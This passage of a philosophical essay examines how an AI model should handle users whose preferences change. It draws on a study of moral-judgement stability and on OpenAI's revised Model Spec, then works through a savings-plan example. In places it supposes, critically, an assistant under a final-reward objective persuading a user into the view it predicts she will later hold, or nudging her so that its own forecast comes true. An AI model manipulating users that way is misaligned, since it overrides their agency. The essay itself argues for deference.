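All these proposals assume that an assistant can tell when a user's preferences have changed. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) tested how steady people's moral judgements are over about two weeks. They asked participants which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight ways, such as how many years of life they would gain, how many dependent children they had and how much they used to drink. Each session had 60 choices, including six that appeared twice in every session.

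The researchers analysed 404 people who completed at least three of the five planned sessions. On average, 6–20% of a person's answers to a repeated choice differed from their usual answer, depending on how many trade-offs the choice involved. These rates are higher than they may seem, because tossing a coin each time would give a rate of only about 35%. But they include choices repeated within a single session, so much of the variation may be wavering rather than a lasting change of view.

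People's answers also showed some sign of drift. The researchers fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session. Models from sessions further apart tended to agree less, though the correlation was weak (−0.12).

They then trained AI models to predict people's choices. For models trained on one person's answers, the error rate was about 16 percentage points higher in the least steady group than in the steadiest. For GPT-2, an old language model trained on everyone's answers, the gap was about 5 points, but it made more errors than the individual models in every group. In the least steady group, predictions also tended to get worse as time passed after training. Some of the gap would exist even if nobody's values had changed, because inconsistent answers are harder to predict.

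The choices alone don't show why someone changed. The steadier participants relied on fewer factors as the sessions went on, but they may have been getting tired or may have worked out what mattered to them. Keswani and colleagues point out that an AI should probably ignore the first kind of change and follow the second, and they recommend asking people for their reasons. Their participants were laypeople making imaginary decisions, and two weeks is a short time for values to change. Still, the study suggests that an assistant's forecasts may be least reliable for the users who change most.

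### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI has taken a position on predicted changes of mind in its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. The version revised on 29 October 2026 is organised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and human agency. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement when instructions don't cover a situation.

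OpenAI wants its models to consider both what a user seems to want now and how the user might respond to more information or time to think, according to a passage the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026). For example, a user might regret sending an angry email, or see on reflection that a harder choice fits their deeper commitments better. The model can raise these points, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made".

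OpenAI's revised Model Spec also has a new subsection on how past conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of what people want, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). As Mowshowitz summarises it, a model should use this context without generalising too far from it or letting it override the details of a request. An old instruction is therefore evidence about what the user wants, and the user can replace that instruction.

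This position avoids the worst results of final reward because it bars a model from acting on approval it only expects. It is less clear about someone like Alice, who asked the assistant in advance not to obey her. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. The angry email example is fairly easy because the sender hasn't asked anyone to stop them.

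Anthropic's constitution for Claude emphasizes character and virtue, which Mowshowitz contrasts with OpenAI's principles and rules of action. An approach based on character leaves more to the model's judgement in a case like Alice's.

### A savings plan

Suppose that in January a woman asks her assistant to move $300 a month into savings until the end of the year, and to hold her to it. In June, with $1,500 saved, she tells it to stop because she would rather spend the money on going out. The assistant predicts that by December she will regret stopping.

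On a concurrentist view, satisfying the wish she had in January can't benefit her once she has lost it. How much the forecast matters depends on what she will regret. If she will want the money in December to pay a deposit on a flat, that desire is about December, and having saved would benefit her then. If she will only wish she had been less frivolous in June, that desire is about the past, and strict concurrentists ignore it. Hare's rule also counts the first desire and ignores the second. Choo would count both, because on his view a desire about the past can benefit her while she has it. The assistant therefore needs to predict what she will want in December as well as whether she will be sorry.

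People who think abandoned desires still count will give her January wish some weight, unless it was conditional on her still having it in June. Dorsey could add that saving is a long-term project she has already begun. On Asker's account, she has cancelled the wish if she has reconsidered it, but it isn't clear that just getting bored with saving counts as reconsidering.

On the simplest present-aim theory, the woman should stop saving unless her other desires in June, perhaps including a wish to be secure in December, outweigh her wish to go out. If Nagel is right, the fact that she will need the deposit in December already gives her a reason to save. Harman would treat the expected regret as evidence that stopping is a mistake, but only if the regret would be reasonable. The evidence would be weak if she would also regret the evenings she missed by continuing to save.

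On Pettigrew's weighted average, a modest doubt about the forecast can reverse the result. Suppose her January self favours continuing by 6 points, her June self favours stopping by 5, and her December self is forecast to favour continuing by 4. With weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, continuing scores 0.8 higher if the forecast is certain. If there is a 30% chance that her December self will instead favour stopping by 4, her expected December rating falls from 4 to 1.6, and stopping scores 0.16 higher.

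Viganò's standard is easier to meet. It requires the woman to leave her later self enough to live on and some freedom to choose, and $1,500 may be sufficient.

Carroll's group compared objectives that conflict in this case. Under initial reward, the assistant should keep saving. Under final reward, it should do whatever will please her most in December, which might mean spending the autumn persuading her that she was right to enjoy herself. ParetoUD rules out any policy that one of her selves would rate below inaction, but it isn't obvious what inaction is here. It could mean that the assistant does nothing in June, in which case the transfers continue, or that the assistant never existed, in which case she might not have saved anything.

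Kanwal and Tran's second limit favours continuing, because she is likely to endorse having continued when December comes. Their third limit would stop the assistant from putting heavy pressure on her. OpenAI's policy, as Mowshowitz quotes it, allows the assistant to mention the likely regret but not to act as if she had already changed her mind back.

Most of the philosophical positions concern what would be good for her or what she has reason to do. They don't by themselves give the assistant authority over her money. Someone can believe she should keep saving and still think the assistant should stop the transfers when she tells it to, as a good human assistant probably would. The case for resisting rests on her request in January to "hold me to it", which could mean anything from a reminder to a refusal.

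### Asking, reminding, delaying and deferring

The assistant should usually begin by asking why she wants to stop. If she has lost her job, she probably never meant the January request to apply, so there is nothing to hold her to. If she has decided that she was saving out of needless anxiety, she has reconsidered the plan itself. If she has had a bad week, the assistant has more reason to hold her to the January request. Asking takes one message and gives the assistant information that Keswani and colleagues couldn't get from choices alone.

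The assistant is justified in reminding her even when its forecast is doubtful, because she asked for help keeping to the plan. A reminder also influences her, so its content matters. The assistant could repeat her reasons from January, tell her how much she has saved, and explain why it expects her to be sorry. She can then correct the forecast if it depends on something that is no longer true, such as a plan to move house. Reminding her again each time she repeats the instruction would pressure her.

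Whether to delay depends heavily on how easily she could undo the decision. Suppose a two-day wait costs her the equivalent of $5 in inconvenience if she doesn't change her mind. If she skips June's transfer, she can make it up in July and lose about $1 in interest, so the wait is worthwhile only if it has more than an 83% chance of changing her mind. If she instead wants to close a fixed-term account and pay a $60 penalty, an 8% chance is enough. These figures assume that she would be right to change her mind, and they count only the inconvenience of the wait, not the imposition of making her wait for her own money.

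The chance in this calculation is the chance that she changes her mind within the two days, not the chance that she regrets her choice in December. The assistant might be 90% sure that she will be sorry and also know that a two-day delay won't make any difference, because she wants to go out all summer. Delay is useful against a passing mood, but if she has a settled preference that she will later regret, it only postpones the same decision.

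| | Easy to undo, such as skipping a transfer | Hard to undo, such as closing the account |
|---|---|---|
| Doubtful forecast | Mention the January plan once and do as she asks | Ask why, explain the penalty and have her confirm |
| Confident forecast | Explain the forecast and do as she asks | Wait as well, if she agreed to a wait in January, and then do as she asks |

In all four cases the assistant ultimately does what she asks. Even a confident forecast can be wrong, since people are bad at predicting what they will want later and nobody has shown that assistants do better. If the assistant stops the transfers, she can restart them in July, but if it refuses and the forecast is wrong, she loses months of doing what she wanted and has nobody to appeal to. The assistant could also make its own forecast come true by telling her every month how much she would have saved.

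Someone who believes her January self should have the final say will find this too weak. But a person who wants a commitment she can't cancel has better ways to make one. She could put the money in an account that doesn't allow withdrawals before December, with terms she can read in advance. Or she could give the power to refuse to a friend, as the young Russian did with his wife, and the friend can listen to her reasons in June.

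The assistant can prevent much of the difficulty by asking in January what she wants it to do if she changes her mind. She might choose one reminder and a two-day wait, with an exception if she loses her job. In June it would then follow the procedure she chose, without having to decide which of her selves to obey.
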